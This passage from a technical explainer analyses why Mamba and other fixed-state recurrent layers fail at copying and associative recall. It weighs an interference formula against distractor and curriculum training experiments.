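With 16 pairs and 16 slots, the right value scores comfortably higher than any wrong value. Halving the slots reduces this margin. With 64 pairs, the highest-scoring wrong value typically scores slightly more than the right one, so the layer fails more often than it succeeds.

Vocabulary size matters much less because the prediction depends on its logarithm. Raising the vocabulary from 1,024 to 50,000 would lower the prediction for 16 pairs and 16 slots from 0.97 to 0.84.

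The constant a also shows how much a layer gains by ignoring useless pairs. A layer with purely random codes retrieves noise from pairs such as B stored under 6, as well as from the real facts, so a is 2. This would reduce recall from 0.97 to 0.81 in the same example. Trained layers suppress these pairs, so a falls to 1. In MQAR, accidental pairs in the filler raise it to about 5/4, because about F/4 of them have accumulated by the time of an average query.

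Interference begins while most of the state's storage is unused. In the example with 97% recall, the 16 values carry 144 bits in total. The layer's state contains 2,048 numbers, which could hold 65,536 bits at 32 bits each, so the values use about 0.2% of that capacity. Storing the numbers more precisely wouldn't help, because the errors come from overlapping codes, not rounding.

Still, the linear layer scales about as well as any fixed-size memory can. Both the formula and the counting bound require the state size to grow in proportion to F log V, so at a fixed precision a better design could reduce it only by a constant factor, though that factor might be large.

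### How closely trained models follow the formula

Koren and colleagues tested the formula by training one-layer models with 500 to 1,000 combinations of width and state size for each set of task settings. In linear models, accuracy depended almost entirely on √(ND/(aF + N)). Plotted against this quantity, accuracies from different widths and state sizes fell close to one curve. A narrow layer with many slots can therefore recall about as well as a wide layer with few.

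The curve's shape is more reliable than its exact position. For 1,024 candidates, the highest random score is typically nearer 3.2σ than the 3.7σ that √(2 ln V) gives. Using 3.2σ would raise the prediction for 16 pairs and eight slots from 0.81 to 0.92. Koren and colleagues derive a correction for this but leave it out of the final formula.

Another approximation errs in the opposite direction by letting value codes use all D dimensions. Trained layers keep value codes perpendicular to key codes, so the two must share those dimensions. The formula may fit as well as it does partly because these errors offset each other.

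Full Mamba layers follow a similar curve if a is about half as large, or 5/8 on MQAR. Koren and colleagues fitted this value to the results rather than predicting it. With 64 pairs, 16 slots and the same width and vocabulary as before, halving a raises the formula's MQAR prediction from 0.32 to 0.71.

They don't explain why full layers do better. Selective update could help by keeping filler out of the state, but excluding every accidental pair would lower a only to 1. Some other part of the block must also reduce interference, perhaps the activation function or the gate.

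All these results use the best of several training runs, but for one set of full Mamba models, Koren and colleagues also show each of the five runs. The boundary between success and failure appears in about the same place in every run, which supports the measurement. The runs differ mainly in isolated cases where training failed.

The fit is weaker for large vocabularies. Koren and colleagues trained a linear layer with 75 slots and a width of 150 on vocabularies from 1,000 to 50,000 and sequences of 1,000 to 4,000 tokens, with one pair for every four tokens. Accuracy fell faster than predicted as the vocabulary grew. After they converted accuracy to the scale inside Φ, the slopes were 1.18 to 1.56 times the predicted slope.

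For a layer with 95% recall at a vocabulary of 1,000, the formula predicts about 76% recall at 50,000, while the steepest measured slope implies about 57%. Koren and colleagues attribute the gap to the formula being approximate. Larger vocabularies may also be harder to train on, which the formula doesn't cover.

### Extra layers and heads

Additional layers can reduce interference if each one looks up the same query with different key codes, because the right answers add up while the errors from other pairs partly cancel. Koren and colleagues prove that a linear model with several layers can recall as well as a single layer with the same total number of slots.

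Their trained models followed this rule. Models with one layer of 12 slots, two layers of six slots each, three layers of four and four layers of three all scored about 38% on the same MQAR task. By the same rule, adding a second eight-slot layer in the earlier example would raise recall from 0.81 to 0.97.

Larger models may not use their depth so efficiently. Most of Mamba-130M's copying depends on the state of one layer, and Okpekpe and Orvieto found that making a model wider improved its copying more than making it deeper did. The theorem shows that copying can be split across layers, but ordinary language training may not produce such a split.

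In Mamba-2, developers can choose which vectors a layer's heads share, and extra heads add capacity only in some of these arrangements. Koren and colleagues compare each arrangement of M heads with a single-head layer. The last column shows the result of their formula for four heads, with 16 pairs, 16 slots, a width of 64 and a vocabulary of 1,024.

| What the heads share | Equivalent single-head layer | Predicted recall |
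|---|---|---|
| B and C, as in standard Mamba-2 | Width D, N slots | 0.97 |
| Nothing | Width D, up to MN slots | Up to 0.99 or more |
| The content and either B or C | Width D/M, N slots | 0.19 |

Sharing the content is harmful because each value must fit into a code with only D/M numbers. In standard Mamba-2, each head stores a different part of the value under the same key, so dividing the layer into heads neither helps nor hurts. Separate B and C vectors give each head its own way of matching keys but require more parameters.

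Experiments with simplified Mamba-2 models supported this ordering. Koren and colleagues add that Dao and Gu's full Mamba-2 models also had worse perplexity when their heads shared content. But perplexity is only loose evidence about recall.

### Four pairs among distractors

Some failures occur with far too few pairs for interference to be a good explanation. In *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, Boesch and Wee gave two-layer models four key-value pairs, followed by distractor tokens and one query. The four answers together carry only 23 bits. Guessing among all possible values gives 1.9% accuracy.

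The table compares the results with the same kinds of layer in one-layer models on lists without distractors:

| Layer | 8 pairs | 32 pairs | 4 pairs, 64 tokens | 4 pairs, 256 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated delta rule with convolution | 100% | 98.3% | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| Mamba-2 reference | 100% | 59.2% | 1.7% | 1.9% |
| RWKV-7 with removal term, no convolution | 100% | 65.3% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Attention | – | – | 100% | 100% |

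Every recurrent model scored at chance, including at an intermediate length of 128 tokens. Limited capacity can't explain this failure with four pairs, because all three models handled eight. Only the gated delta rule with a convolution stored 32 pairs almost perfectly, although Boesch and Wee say this of the recurrent layers in general. Their Mamba-2 implementation, which trains less well than the official one, reached 59%.

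Boesch and Wee argue that the models never learned to store the listed pairs and ignore the distractors. Training scored only one answer at the end of each sequence, which gave the models little information about what they should have written earlier. Distractors then overwrote the pairs before the query arrived.

They also argue against fading, because accuracy didn't fall with distance. This is weak evidence, since a model already at chance has no room to get worse. The models' failure even at 64 tokens is more informative.

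Overwriting doesn't fully explain the failure at 64 tokens either. A sequence of that length has room for fewer than 32 separate key-value pairs, including the distractors. The gated delta-rule layer could recall 32 pairs in the other test, so it might have succeeded here even if it had stored everything. Its failure suggests that training never produced a working recall circuit.

### Teaching the model with shorter distances

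Boesch and Wee then kept the gated delta-rule model unchanged and varied its training. In one version, each sequence contained several queries, and the loss included all of them. In another, the distance between the pairs and the query varied from zero to the full length. They call this a distance curriculum, although the distances were random and didn't start short. Tests always used the full distance.

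| Training on 64-token sequences | Runs with accuracy above 80% |
|---|---|
| Several scored queries | 1 of 10 |
| Varied distance | 7 of 10 |
| Both | 6 of 10 |

Varying the distance therefore helped much more than scoring extra answers. Some runs reached 100%, so the architecture can solve the task. These models read each sequence both forwards and backwards, which an ordinary language model can't do. But with both changes, a version that only read forwards succeeded in five of ten runs, so reading backwards isn't necessary.

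Short distances may help because the model can learn to join and retrieve a pair before it has to retain it through many distractors. This would also help explain why Aryaman Arora and colleagues' Mamba models learned recall from a single scored answer per sequence. The queried pair could be anywhere in the list, including near the end, so their training included short distances as well as long ones.

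Longer sequences needed a more careful training schedule. Boesch and Wee used distractor pairs that repeated the original keys with new values, and the model had to return the first value. At 256 tokens, random distances failed in all nine runs, while gradually increasing the distance worked in four of five. At 512 tokens, the gradual schedule failed in all six runs. When the distance increased only while accuracy stayed above 60%, all six runs succeeded, averaging 95% accuracy.

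The apparent limit on length therefore came from the training schedule, at least up to 512 tokens. The architecture also mattered. On 64-token sequences with repeated keys, models trained on the gradual schedule succeeded in nine of ten runs with a convolution and in none of ten without one. One-layer models also failed on this version of the task, even with the convolution.

Boesch and Wee report that a similar schedule also helped recurrent models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters that they had converted from transformers. But these models scored at chance on tokens outside the range used in recall training, so they had learned to retrieve particular tokens rather than to perform induction on arbitrary pairs.

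None of the curriculum experiments used Mamba, but it might also benefit from a curriculum because its step size lets it protect stored information. Huang and colleagues trained a Mamba state layer, without the convolution or gate, to remember the fifth token of a 50-token sequence. It scored 100% when the input included each token's position and 8% when it didn't. In the successful models, the state forgot almost everything before the target token and almost nothing afterwards. Mamba can therefore learn what to keep when the input clearly marks it.

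Mamba lacks the delta rule's removal term, so repeated keys would be harder for it, and the gated delta rule's success on that task is poor evidence about Mamba. Training Mamba with its official code on the simpler distractor test, with and without varied distances, would show whether the result also holds for Mamba.

### Which cause fits which failure

The number of bits in Mamba's state limits how much it can copy or recall, and no training method can raise that limit. But copying and recall fail far below it, so a shortage of bits doesn't explain any of the failures described here.

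Interference is the best-supported explanation when accuracy falls gradually as a list grows. In small linear models, the formula closely predicts this decline and also predicts the benefit of a larger state. Ben-Kish and colleagues' results with Falcon-Mamba fit the same pattern, although stronger fading could also explain them.

Training is the more likely cause when a model fails with only a few pairs, or when the same architecture succeeds after a change in its training. The distractor experiments show this for the gated delta rule. For Mamba, the closest evidence is that better starting weights let a model with a small state copy as well as one with a much larger state.

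Poor training can also create interference by leading a layer to store pairs that will never be queried, because the formula's F includes every pair that interferes with the read. With 16 slots, a width of 64 and a vocabulary of 1,024, a layer that stores only four pairs should recall them more than 99.9% of the time. If it also stores 60 useless pairs of the same kind, predicted recall falls to 44%. Either a larger state or learning to ignore the useless pairs would help.

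Ordinary text makes that choice difficult, since any neighbouring pair of tokens might recur. For one layer of Mamba-130M, which has a width of 768 and 16 slots, the formula with a = 1 gives a rough estimate of 99% recall with about 240 stored pairs and 50% with about 550. A layer that stored every neighbouring pair would reach these limits after a few hundred tokens, although its raw bits could hold 25,000.

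This estimate can't account for every failure. The 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba is more than three times as wide, so the formula predicts almost perfect copying of 300 random tokens, yet the model copied no shuffled string of that length. The formula assumes the whole width is available for recall, but a language model also needs it for other information. It also assumes each key has only one value, but common words in a shuffled passage have several different successors. Fading and a poor choice of what to store could also contribute, and a test that scores only whole strings can't separate these causes.
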